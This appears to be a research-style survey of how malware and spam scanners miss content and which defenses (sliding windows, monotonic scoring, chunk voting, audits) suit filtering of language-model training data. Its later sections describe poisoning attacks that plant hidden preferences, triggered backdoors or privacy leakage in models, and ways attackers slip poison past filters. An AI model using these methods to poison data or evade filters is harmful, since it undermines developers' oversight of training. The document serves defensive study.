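A scanner has to unpack an archive to scan it, and it relies on the archive's own description of its contents. CERT Coordination Center's *Anti-virus software may not properly scan malformed zip archives* (2004) warned that some scanners relied on false descriptions and so missed the contents. Of the 16 vendors on the center's list, 14 had provided no statement. Finjan, one of the other two, reported that its web product could use either of two outside scanning engines. One engine missed the test files, and the other treated a malformed archive as a threat in itself, so it did not need to unpack the archive correctly.

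A similar problem came up in March 2026, when about 60 of 63 scanners missed malware in malformed ZIP files, according to Malwarebytes' *Zombie ZIP method can fool antivirus during the first scan* (2026). The CERT Coordination Center published a warning but withdrew it about two weeks later in *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines"* (2026). Ordinary unpacking programs could not open the files either, so an attacker would also have to get a special program onto the victim's computer. Cisco confirmed that ClamAV could not scan the files but treated this as "a hardening suggestion", not a vulnerability. Content that a scanner misses is much less dangerous if the receiving program can't read it either, as with the web advertisements that neither the filter nor the language model receives.

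The program that receives a file can often read it even when a malware scanner cannot. Jana and Shmatikov (2012), in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, tested 36 scanners and found that every one misread the type or structure of some infected files that ordinary programs could open. Their analysis of defenses is more useful here than their 45 individual cases, because most of the obvious defenses proved inadequate.

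Writing a better parser (the code that works out a file's structure) is hard because a scanner on a mail server would have to reproduce the behavior of every program that any recipient might use, including its bugs. Even developers who try to match another program's behavior struggle. Of 743 compatibility bugs between OpenOffice and Microsoft Office, 238 came from the way the programs processed files. Rejecting every irregular file would block too many files, since up to 68 percent of Windows programs in circulation deviate from the official format. Rewriting files into a standard form is difficult for the same reason, because it requires reading them correctly first.

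The most promising remedy was for the scanner and the receiving program to interpret the file in the same way. Some of the tests on compressed files failed to evade ClamAV because it used essentially the same decompression code as the program that would open them. Jana and Shmatikov propose a more general design in which an application parses a file in a restricted process, sends the result to the scanner and uses that result only if the scanner detects nothing harmful. The process is restricted because a harmful file may attack the parser. The equivalent in a dataset pipeline is to score the final training text.

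Packed programs are harder still to scan because they store their real code in compressed or encrypted form and restore it only when they run. ClamAV can unpack some common formats. For others, a defender can run the program in an isolated environment and watch what it does, but some malware behaves differently when it detects that it is being watched.

### MalConv and its successor

MalConv, a neural network introduced in 2018, reads a file's raw bytes instead of parsing it. *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection* (Raff, Fleshman and colleagues, 2020) explains that the network turns each byte into eight numbers, then applies 128 pattern detectors to each stretch of about 500 bytes. For each detector, it keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the file. A final stage uses these 128 numbers to classify the file as malicious or benign.

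MalConv read only the first 2 MB of a file. Even with that limit, training it took 128 GB of GPU memory, because the network had to store intermediate results for every stretch of the file. Other teams reduced the limit to save computation, in one case to 100 KB. In the collection that Raff and colleagues used, 14.2 percent of files were larger than 2 MB, and the largest was 271 MB.

They removed the limit by exploiting the fact that only the strongest responses affect the verdict. Their program first goes through the file in overlapping pieces, without storing the intermediate results, and notes where each detector responded most strongly. It then runs the full training calculation on those stretches alone. With 128 detectors and stretches of 512 bytes, that is at most

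128 × 512 = 65,536 bytes,

however long the file is. The memory needed for training therefore no longer depends on file length.

| Network | Time per pass through the training data | Graphics memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, first 2 MB | 21 h 29 min | 128 GB | 91.27% |
| MalConv, whole file | 1 h 10 min | 1.1 GB | 91.14% |
| Successor, whole file | 4 h 5 min | 2.2 GB | 93.29% |

The successor also summarizes the whole file and uses the summary to determine which features matter. For example, code that connects to the internet is unremarkable alone, but it is a warning sign if the file also contains suspicious web addresses thousands of bytes away. This change accounts for the gain of about two percentage points.

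Reading whole files made no appreciable difference to accuracy by itself. A team that looked only at accuracy on ordinary files would have had no reason to make the change, just as reading past 3,000 characters seemed unnecessary for the spam filters. Raff and colleagues wanted to read whole files because malware authors try to evade detection, and a fixed limit on how much a scanner reads makes that easy.

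Reading whole files did not make the networks robust, however. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) used only files of up to 1 MB, which the networks could read in full. They added content to 500 malicious files without changing what the files did. Adding about 4 KB in one test lowered MalConv's detection rate from 94.2 to 35.6 percent and its successor's from 95.0 to 76.8 percent. Another kind of addition lowered the rates to 22.2 and 62.6 percent.

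Adding harmless content can change the verdict even in networks that keep only the strongest response of each detector. The new content can't weaken the responses to signs of malware, but it can trigger detectors that respond to signs of legitimate software. The final stage then counts those responses against the evidence of malware.

### Classifiers that count only suspicious evidence

A monotonic classifier prevents this because its suspicion can only rise, never fall, when content is added. A simple version computes

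score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, with every *w*ᵢ ≥ 0,

and flags the file if the score is at least zero. Each *x*ᵢ is 1 if the file contains feature *i* and 0 if it does not, and *b* is a negative starting value. Adding feature *i* changes *x*ᵢ from 0 to 1 and so changes the score by *w*ᵢ, which can't be negative.

Suppose *b* is −5 and a file contains three suspicious features, each with a weight of 2, so its score is 1. In an ordinary classifier, an attacker could add six harmless features, each with a weight of −0.5, to lower the score to −2 and clear the file. In a monotonic classifier, features typical of harmless files end up with weights of about zero, so adding them leaves the score at about 1. The attacker would have to remove or disguise one of the suspicious features, which is harder to do without breaking the program.

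Fleshman, Raff and colleagues tested this on malware and spam in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018). They assumed an attacker who knew the classifier completely but could only add content. Besides MalConv, they used a simpler malware classifier based on six-byte sequences and two spam filters based on words.

| Classifier | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, non-negative | Evasion, ordinary | Evasion, non-negative |
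|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| Six-byte sequences | 95.5% | 91.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam, 2006 messages | 96.5% | 82.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam, 2007 messages | 99.7% | 93.6% | 100% | 0% |

The accuracy figures are for unaltered files and messages. The constraint nearly doubled MalConv's error rate, from 5.9 to 10.6 percent, mostly because the network missed more malware. Fleshman and colleagues consider this acceptable, since antivirus companies usually prefer a missed detection to a false alarm. For the 2006 spam, however, the error rate rose fivefold, and the share of flagged messages that were legitimate rose from 2.6 to 8.8 percent. The filter still did better than Jorgensen and colleagues' multiple-instance filter did under the most extreme attack on it.

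A milder remedy is to limit the weight of any single feature, which Lowd and Meek tried on a spam filter. Fleshman and colleagues cite an Android malware detector that was built to resist attack, but its detection rate still fell from 95 to 60 percent when the attacker could add features.

The 0.6 percent of files that evaded the non-negative MalConv did so because of a mistake in how the network handled short files. It padded them to a fixed length with a special value, which training had made count slightly toward a malware verdict. Adding any content, even random bytes, replaced some of the padding and lowered the score. Setting the padding's contribution to zero would fix this. An auditor therefore has to check that adding content cannot lower the score through any input to the classifier, including inputs that do not come from the document.

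The output stage can also break the guarantee. Some networks compute one score for malware and another for harmless software, then compare the two. Even if all the weights are non-negative, added content can then raise the harmless score above the malware score. Fleshman and colleagues warned about this design and used a single score in their malware and spam detectors. Gibert and colleagues report that a non-negative MalConv released for a competition had the flaw anyway. They also could not reproduce the original results and left the method out of their comparison. The mathematical argument does not depend on those results, but the measured loss of accuracy is less certain.

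The guarantee also requires the classifier to read the whole file. If it stops reading at a fixed length, content added near the start can push suspicious content past the limit and lower the score. Raff and colleagues therefore argue that reading files of any length makes non-negative weights more effective.

Averaging the points would also let harmless words dilute a suspicious passage, even if none of them has negative points. Adding up the points avoids this, but if ordinary words earn even a few points, long documents will accumulate enough to cause false alarms.

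Microsoft added its first monotonic classifiers to its Defender antivirus service in late 2018, after researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed using them to detect malware. One purpose was to catch malware with a valid digital signature, which normally identifies a program's publisher and makes the program look trustworthy. Criminals had obtained such signatures by impersonating real companies. A monotonic classifier does not count a signature in a program's favor, so it can still flag the program.

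These classifiers detected less malware overall than ordinary ones, so Microsoft ran both kinds and combined the results. It reported that one of these classifiers blocked malware that every other model missed, on an average of 200,000 devices a month. This is good evidence that a less accurate classifier can still be useful alongside others, although Microsoft was describing its own product and did not say how many false alarms the classifiers caused.

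### Letting each part of a file vote

Another defense limits the influence of any added content. Gibert and colleagues, in a 2024 paper extending their 2023 method, trained a classifier on short stretches of files. To judge a new file, their system splits it into chunks that do not overlap, classifies each one separately and takes a majority vote, with a tie counting as malware.

The vote makes it possible to prove that a limited change can't alter the verdict. If an attacker inserts *p* bytes into a file and each chunk has *z* bytes, the change can affect at most

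Δ = ⌈*p* ÷ *z*⌉ + 1 chunks,

where the brackets mean rounding up. In the worst case, every affected chunk votes "harmless". The file therefore remains classified as malware if

malware votes ≥ harmless votes + Δ.

Overwriting existing content does more damage because each affected chunk can both remove a malware vote and add a harmless one, so the required margin is 2Δ.

Suppose a file of 102,400 bytes is split into 200 chunks of 512 bytes, of which 150 vote "malware" and 50 vote "harmless". The margin is 100 votes, so a single insertion of up to 50,688 bytes, about half the size of the file, cannot change the verdict. Nor can overwriting up to 25,088 bytes, about a quarter of the file. These limits hold regardless of what the attacker writes or knows about the classifier.

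With MalConv and 512-byte chunks, the method classified 96.1 percent of unaltered files correctly, compared with 97.0 percent for the ordinary network. The next table gives the share of files that the method is guaranteed to classify correctly after an insertion.

| Inserted content, relative to the original file | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 94.9% |
| 50% | 85.6% |
| 80% | 65.1% |
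| 90% | 43.1% |
| 100% | 0% |

The guarantee no longer holds once the added content is as large as the original file, because the new chunks can then outvote all the old ones. This is a serious weakness where attackers can pad files with almost no effort. Smaller chunks generally helped, because they give a short file more votes and a small change affects a smaller share of them.

The guarantee for insertions also requires the chunks of original content to stay the same. If the program split the file every 512 bytes, content inserted in the middle would shift everything after it and change the later chunks. The 2024 version therefore finds the file's sections and pads each one to a whole number of chunks before splitting it. This makes the scanner partly dependent on parsing again, because it has to identify the sections correctly.

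The researchers also tried an attack that combined several kinds of added content. MalConv detected 33.0 percent of the altered malware without a defense and 85.2 percent with the vote, and the method could guarantee detection of 81.6 percent. MalConv's successor improved much less with the vote, from 81.0 percent to 83.0 percent. But that network had detected only 62.6 percent in one of the simpler tests, so the combined attack had not found the most effective changes. Detection rates under a particular attack can overstate a system's robustness, so the guaranteed figures are more informative.

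*RS-Del* (2023) describes an alternative defense in which a network classifies many copies of a file, each with random bytes deleted. Gibert and colleagues report that it could guarantee 91 percent accuracy against changes of up to 128 bytes, but many attacks change far more. The defense also cuts every file to 2 MB to speed up training, so even a defense designed to provide mathematical guarantees can leave part of a file unread.

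A majority vote suits files in which most chunks look malicious. It would miss a short piece of harmful code inserted into a harmless 100 MB program, an example from Rosenberg and colleagues. With 512-byte chunks, nearly 200,000 harmless votes would outweigh the few malicious ones. A poisoned comment on a long web page is much more like this example, so a filter for such comments would do better to judge the page by its most suspicious chunk.

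### What combining scanners can and cannot fix

An ensemble combines the verdicts of several classifiers, and it helps most when they make different mistakes. If five classifiers each miss 20 percent of attacks and their errors are independent, all five will miss a given attack only 0.03 percent of the time. If they all miss it for the same reason, adding classifiers does not help.

Microsoft tries to make its Defender models differ in the errors they make. Some specialize in particular threats, such as harmful scripts, and others use only approximate fingerprints of files. A second layer of models then combines their results. Microsoft research lead Holly Stewart calls this diversity "really key to having a tamper-resilient machine learning system". Raff and colleagues report that the antivirus company Avast's accuracy on ordinary files rose by 4 percent when it combined a network that read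 raw bytes with features chosen by experts. The gain shows that the two sources of evidence complemented each other, but the comparison did not test them against attackers.

The monotonic classifiers in Defender are stronger evidence for using diverse classifiers against attackers, because they fail differently from the ordinary ones. Adding harmless features to malware may mislead an ordinary classifier but not a monotonic one. Malware with few suspicious features may get past the monotonic classifier, but the ordinary classifiers may still detect it as unusual. The rule for combining scores has to preserve this advantage. If the system averages them, very low scores from the ordinary classifiers can outweigh a high score from the monotonic one, and the combined system is no longer monotonic.

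Jana and Shmatikov found that some altered files got past all 36 malware scanners they tested. Some scanners caught files that others missed, so using several would have helped in those cases, though it would have required considerable computation. The scanners came from competing companies and had different databases of known malware, but each had to work out a file's structure before it could search the contents. If they all get the structure wrong in the same way, having different databases doesn't help. Five dataset classifiers with different designs would have the same problem if they all read only the first 512 tokens of the same extracted text.

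## Which defenses carry over to dataset curation

A defense from email or malware scanning is worth copying if it closes a gap in dataset filters, developers can afford to run it on billions of documents, and it leaves a well-informed attacker with few options. The table applies these tests to the main candidates.

| Defense | Gap it closes | Main cost at corpus scale | What an informed attacker could still do |
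|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding windows | Unread text | Reading most tokens about twice | Write poison that looks innocent |
| Maximum of the window scores | Outweighed text | More false alarms in long documents | Put reassuring text next to the poison |
| One normalized copy for filter and model | Misread text | Lost notation in code and mathematics | Use misspellings that normalization leaves alone |
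| Monotonic scoring | Outweighed text | More errors on ordinary prose | Avoid suspicious wording |
| Filters with different views | Blind spots of a single filter | Extra computation and false alarms | Look for a blind spot they share |
| Provenance checks | Innocent-looking poison | Record-keeping, and text lost from unknown sources | Post on a trusted site or buy an expired domain |
| Retraining | Attacks already seen | A steady supply of labels | Change the attack |

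### Reading the whole document

Sliding windows are the most direct remedy for a length limit. Suppose a classifier reads the 3,000-token bicycle guide in windows of 512 tokens, each starting 256 tokens after the previous one. The number of windows is

1 + ⌈(3,000 − 512) ÷ 256⌉ = 1 + ⌈9.72⌉ = 11.

Neighboring windows share at least 256 tokens, so any passage up to that length falls entirely within at least one window. Six windows without overlap would take about half as much compute, but a poisoned passage could be split between two windows.

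Eleven windows take roughly 11 times the computation of one, but most documents are shorter than the guide and would need fewer. Starting a new window every 256 tokens would produce roughly 2 billion windows for the 410 million pretraining documents that O'Brien and colleagues filtered, or about five per document.

In their most thorough pipeline, about 70 percent of the filtering compute went into writing and labeling example documents and training the classifier, rather than into reading the corpus. The compute needed for these steps does not grow with the size of the corpus.

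Developers can save compute on quality scoring rather than on exclusion filtering. Jia and colleagues estimate that scoring their candidate documents over the full 128,000-token span takes between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours, and they got almost equally good models when they scored half as much text. A pipeline could therefore run its quality classifier on a sample of each document and its exclusion filter on the whole text.

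A model with a long context window could read the whole guide at once, but it might still overlook a short passage. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, mixed harmful and harmless sentences into texts of 600 to 6,000 tokens and asked three language models to list the harmful ones. The models missed more of them as the texts grew longer. They generally did best when about a quarter of the text was harmful, and found harmful sentences most reliably at the beginning. These models date from 2024 and have only seven or eight billion parameters, so current ones may do better. But even models of about that size are expensive to run over a whole corpus.

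### Eleven chances to be wrong

Each window is another chance of a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of clean windows, and the errors are independent, the share of clean 3,000-token documents with at least one flagged window is

1 − 0.99¹¹ ≈ 10.5 percent.

To hold that share at 1 percent, the developer needs an error rate per window of

1 − 0.99^(1/11) ≈ 0.09 percent.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because neighboring windows share half their text and a document about an awkward subject may cause false flags in several windows. The true share of clean documents flagged is therefore probably between 1 and 10.5 percent, and the developer has to measure it on documents of realistic length.

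Raising the threshold to flag fewer clean windows also lets more poison through. Suppose clean windows' scores follow a bell curve, and poisoned windows' scores follow the same curve shifted upward by three standard deviations. A threshold that flags 1 percent of clean windows then catches 75 percent of poisoned ones, while one that flags 0.09 percent of clean windows catches only 45 percent.

Long documents make this problem worse. The 25,000-token PDF needs 97 windows, and at a 1 percent error rate per window, a clean PDF of that length has a 62 percent chance of a false alarm. If a developer raised the threshold for longer documents to avoid these false alarms, an attacker could weaken the filter by adding pages.

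O'Brien and colleagues accepted false alarms instead. They normally flagged a document if the classifier scored any chunk of it above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the data for the last stage of training, where the classifier checked only documents that the term search had flagged, this removed about 5 percent of all documents, compared with about 2 percent at a threshold of 0.5. Most developers can accept losing 5 percent, but the term search had already cleared most of the documents that could have caused false alarms.

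Very small windows make false positives harder to control. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser had the models judge online comments one at a time, the most precise of the three caught 94 percent of the toxic comments, but more than half of the comments it flagged were harmless. Their figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 13 percent of harmless comments. At that rate, a harmless page of 20 sentences would have about a 7 percent chance of passing.

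### A light first pass and a closer look

A cascade can bring the error rate down without such a strict threshold. A light classifier might flag 5 percent of clean windows, and a stronger model might then clear 98 percent of those. Together they would wrongly flag

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1 percent

of clean windows, or about 1.1 percent of clean 3,000-token documents. The stronger model would read only about a twentieth of the windows.

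Anthropic uses this arrangement to screen conversations with its chatbots. The light classifier can raise more false alarms there because a flagged exchange goes to the stronger classifier instead of immediately being refused. For training data, the light classifier's misses matter more. If the first stage catches 95 percent of poisoned windows and the second catches 90 percent of those, the cascade catches only about 86 percent. A strong second stage can also perform worse than hoped on real documents, as it did for Chen and colleagues.

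Deleting only the flagged passage means that false alarms remove less clean text. If a filter wrongly flags 1 percent of clean windows, a developer who deletes whole documents would lose about 10.5 percent of clean guides. Deleting only the flagged windows would remove about 2 percent of their text, since most tokens lie in two windows. Token-level filters can remove even shorter pieces of text.

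Developers already edit documents in this way to improve quality. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company JD.com, describes a small classifier that judges web pages line by line and removes advertisements and menus. A similar classifier could remove suspicious lines, though a poisoned line in good prose is much harder to recognize than a menu.

### Ensembles with the same blind spot

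If three filters each miss 20 percent of poisoned passages and their errors are independent, together they would miss only 0.8 percent. But if all three stop reading at token 512, they all miss any passage in the last 83 percent of the bicycle guide. Together they would catch about 17 percent of passages placed at random, while a single filter with the same 20 percent miss rate that reads the whole guide would catch 80 percent. An attacker who knows the limit would put the passage after token 512, where the three filters would catch nothing.

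Diversity in what the filters read therefore matters more than the number of models. Ali and colleagues trained quality classifiers to reproduce the ratings of three different language models, but all the classifiers use the same embedding model to turn each document into numbers. The parts they don't share account for less than 1 percent of the parameters. This design is very efficient because the pipeline processes each document once and can add more ratings with little extra computation. But no classifier can recover a detail that the embedding model loses.

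A more useful filter to pair with such a classifier would examine information that the classifier does not. A character-based filter might recognize words that the tokenizer breaks up, and a program that compares documents across the dataset might find a phrase repeated on unrelated websites. A check on the page's source would not depend on the wording.

How filters are combined matters as much as which filters are chosen. When an ensemble is meant to exclude documents, a flag from one filter should normally be enough to remove a document or send it for closer review. Ensembles of quality classifiers are often meant to keep more documents instead. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC*, combined classifiers partly because the strict filtering behind two earlier datasets had discarded 90 percent of the data. If a document needs to pass only one classifier to be admitted, each added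 classifier gives an attacker another chance to get poisoned text into the dataset.

*JoyAI-LLM Flash* describes a stricter rule for source code. A large model scored each sample program ten times, and the developers kept the lowest score to reduce the effect of chance. They then trained a smaller model on these scores. Keeping the lowest score makes a single lucky rating harmless, but all ten ratings can still miss the same problem because they come from the same model.

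Developers can measure how often their filters miss the same passages. If three independent filters each miss 20 percent of poisoned passages, about eight out of 1,000 poisoned test passages should get past all three. If 150 do, adding a fourth filter of the same kind will probably help very little, and the developer should find out what those passages have in common.

### When context should lower suspicion

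Under a monotonic rule, adding content to a file never lowers suspicion. This suits malware detection, because a harmful program stays harmful whatever else is in the file. But in prose, context can make a passage harmless. A bicycle guide may quote bad advice from an old manual to correct it, and under a strictly monotonic filter the correction could not lower suspicion.

Some developers use context to make text safer. *Safety Pretraining* describes a method that rewrites unsafe web pages into safer narratives instead of only deleting them. A filter that only counted suspicious words might reject the rewritten pages too.

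Other pipelines allow isolated bad words. The German pipeline in *From Data to Device* removes a page only when the proportion of profane words exceeds a limit, so one swear word does not get a long article removed. This rule is reasonable for profanity, but if it were used against poison, an attacker could stay under the limit by adding harmless text.

A compromise is for the classifier to judge each sentence in the context of a window of surrounding text, and for the pipeline to score the document by its highest-scoring window. Harmless text elsewhere in the document then cannot lower the score produced by a suspicious paragraph.

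This version is not perfectly monotonic, because text inserted near the start shifts all later text into different windows. Starting a window at every paragraph would keep earlier additions from changing later windows, but it would increase the amount of text the filter has to read. An attacker could still put a reassuring sentence beside the poison, but the language model would also train on that sentence, which might weaken the poison's effect.

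A strictly monotonic filter still makes sense as a second check, which is how Microsoft used its own. It would flag many harmless documents, so it should send flagged documents for closer inspection and leave the decision to another filter.

### Rules for text that no filter has read

Even a careful pipeline will leave some text unread because files exceed limits, extractors crash and classifiers time out. A developer can drop the unread text, split the document into pieces that a filter can read, or send the text for review. The text should stay out of training until a filter or reviewer has checked it.

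Dropping is the simplest policy, but it can remove much of a dataset. With a 512-token limit, a developer would lose at least 58 percent of the text in O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining set. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a report on a dataset of German academic web pages and PDFs, shows that a small share of documents can account for much of the loss. The 3 percent of its PDFs with more than 100 pages contain 41 percent of the PDF tokens. Documents that hit a limit during extraction make up 3 percent of the PDFs and 17 percent of the tokens. The developers kept these documents and labeled them, so users can choose their own policy.

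The length rule in *Olmo 3* drops very long documents, which keeps any parts the filters would not read out of the training data. The rule takes almost no computation, but it also discards the kind of text a model needs to learn to use a long context window.

Splitting keeps more of the text. The developers of JoyAI-LLM Flash cut PDFs at blank lines into pieces of about 4,096 tokens and then scored the pieces. This prevents an author from using a good introduction to get a bad chapter past the filter. But the pieces must fit within the classifier's input limit, because a filter limited to 512 tokens would process only an eighth of each 4,096-token piece.

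A model trained only on short pieces would learn little about long documents, but a developer can rejoin the pieces after filtering. For long-context training, the JoyAI team built code sequences of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens from material that had already passed its filters. Rejoined pieces need another check if a harmful passage could look harmless when split in two.

Human review works only for small numbers of documents. Having people spend a minute on each of 1 percent of 410 million documents would take about 68,000 hours, or 34 working years. A stronger model has to do most of the reviewing, and people can then inspect groups of similar documents and the documents it flags as most puzzling.

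All three policies require the pipeline to track what it has read. A dataset pipeline should not repeat ClamAV's older practice of marking oversized files "OK". It needs a separate status for documents that it has not fully read, including those where the filter crashed or timed out. For every document, it can compare the tokens that the exclusion filter scored with those in the final training text, and it should hold back the document if any training tokens lack a score.

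### An audit with marked passages

Logs show how much text a classifier received, but not whether it would have flagged a bad passage. An auditor can test this by planting harmless marked passages in ordinary documents. The filter must flag each passage when it stands alone. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell whether the classifier missed a planted passage because it never received the text or because it couldn't recognize it. If the filter's real targets are too dangerous to use, the auditor can train a copy of the classifier to flag a made-up subject, such as repairs to a nonexistent bicycle gear, and leave the rest of the pipeline unchanged.

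Each passage should contain an invented name so that the auditor can trace it. The auditor places copies at the beginning, middle and end of short and long documents, and at points between. Some copies should be paragraphs and others should be in tables, lists, comments or footnotes, because Zhang and colleagues found that results depend on format.

The auditor must run the documents through the complete pipeline, starting with the saved HTML or PDF. For each one, the auditor records whether the passage reached the classifier, whether the filter flagged it and whether it remains in the training text. A passage that the extractor removes from both the filter's input and the training text should not count as a miss.

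Ghorbanpour and Fraser ran 128 trials for each setting, which would be a reasonable number here too. Four document lengths, five depths and six formats make 120 combinations, so 128 trials of each would require 15,360 test documents. If the true detection rate were 90 percent, 128 trials would measure the rate for each combination to within about five percentage points. The auditor should also run the same documents without the marked passages to count false alarms.

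The pattern of misses helps to identify the fault:

| Pattern in the detection rate | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Falls to zero beyond a certain depth | A length limit |
| Falls at every depth as documents get longer | Averaging |
| Falls only in tables or comments | Faulty extraction |
| Dips at regular intervals | Windows that cut passages in two |
| Varies with the subject of the surrounding text | A classifier that context misleads |

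The auditor should repeat the test with new passages after any change to the extractor, the tokenizer or the length limits. If the old passages end up in the classifier's training data, the classifier may learn to recognize the invented names and score well without having improved. The pipeline must also delete the test documents before training.

### Unknown authors and late feedback

Email providers know which domain sent a message, and their users report spam within hours. That feedback made retraining work well for spam filters. A dataset developer may discover poisoned data only after training a model, perhaps months after the data passed the filter.

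Web addresses are also weaker evidence of a text's source than authenticated email, since domains change hands and strangers comment on reputable sites. Provenance records are most useful if they cover each part of a page separately, so that a filter can treat an editor's article differently from a comment beneath it.

If a developer stores the source, crawl time and filter scores for each document, they can use one confirmed attack to look for others from the same source. This helps even when the records can't be used to predict which sources will supply poisoned documents. Deleting the poisoned documents improves the next dataset, but it does not remove what an existing model has learned from them.

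Curators can learn of some poisoning attempts before training from online forums. In 931,640 Reddit posts, Zhang and colleagues found 3,312 actions against AI that people discussed or reported taking. In the communities devoted to the dispute over AI, 4.6 percent of these actions involved data poisoning, and some posts gave the addresses of poisoning services. Monitoring such forums is inexpensive, but it reveals only attackers who discuss their actions.

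Developers can also create their own feedback by training a small model on each new source and testing it for unexpected changes. A clean result would be only mildly reassuring, because a test without the trigger would miss a backdoor and some attacks work better on larger models. Developers will therefore have to retrain largely on poison made by themselves or other researchers, which may look quite different from a real attacker's.

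### What full coverage cannot catch

A filter can scan every token of a poisoned dataset and still miss the poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a language model give short answers to ordinary questions while instructed to favor a particular person, country or religion. They then removed every answer in which they could detect a reference to the favored subject. One remaining answer defines an API as "A software intermediary." Other models, including some from other developers, still picked up the preference when trained on the remaining answers.

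The team tested 11 defenses that work on the data. One had a model paraphrase every answer. Another was a language-model judge that knew the method and the favored subject and had seen examples. Neither this kind of judge nor a word-frequency test caught more than 6 percent of the poisoned examples, although both had caught every one in a conventional backdoor dataset.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the favored subject when asked for its favorite in the relevant category. Models trained on clean answers almost never did.

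| Favored subject | Poison that the informed judge caught | Random 10% of examples removed | After the informed judge | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 1.4% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 2.3% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 2.8% | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Paraphrasing helped more than the judge did. In the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut the rate for Reagan from 78 to 24 percent, although the rate for the United Kingdom rose. No defense stopped the attack consistently. In a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, the researchers write that they don't know what the poison is. It is not confined to answers related to the favored subject or to the exact wording of the answers.

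The main experiments favored the attacker because every example in the dataset was poisoned. The effect depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, not their number. The attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 and 6,000. It is therefore a greater concern for a developer who gets a whole fine-tuning set from one supplier than for one who filters a web crawl. Mixing data from several independent suppliers should weaken the attack.

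Testing the finished model worked better than filtering the data in the simplest case. When the researchers asked models directly about their preferences, a judge flagged every evaluation of models poisoned by the standard attack, compared with 30 percent of evaluations of clean models. The same questions were much less effective on models that showed the preference only after a trigger.

A few innocent-looking poisoned examples can also escape detection. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied models that developers fine-tune on examples collected from the public. They planted ordinary-looking questions and answers that made the model more likely to reveal other contributors' questions. With 50 planted examples, the share of those questions that an outsider could recover almost word for word from one model rose from 2.38 to 8.84 percent.

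Furukawa and Oprea then mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tried four detectors in ten settings. In five settings, the detectors found none of the poisoned examples. A detector that looked for unusual answers had the best balance between catching poison and avoiding false alarms. It found 39 percent of the poisoned examples, and 37 percent of the examples it flagged were poisoned. In another setting, a detector found 40 percent, but only 2 percent of what it flagged was poisoned, and removing duplicates had probably left about five distinct poisoned texts in the data.

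A language-model judge that read both the question and the answer flagged 4 percent of the poisoned examples. Only 1.7 percent of the examples it flagged were poisoned, slightly less than with random selection. The poisoned examples were short, relevant and harmless in themselves, so they contained little for the judge to flag.

Controls on how people contribute and how the model trains may help more here than another classifier. When outsiders could supply only the prompts and the developer's own model wrote the replies, 100 planted examples raised recovery from the same model to 3.49 percent, compared with 8.44 percent when outsiders wrote both the prompts and the replies. Training the model to predict only the answers also reduced the leakage, although the poison still increased it in most cases. A limit on examples per account would force an attacker to open more accounts, giving the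 developer another chance to notice the attack.
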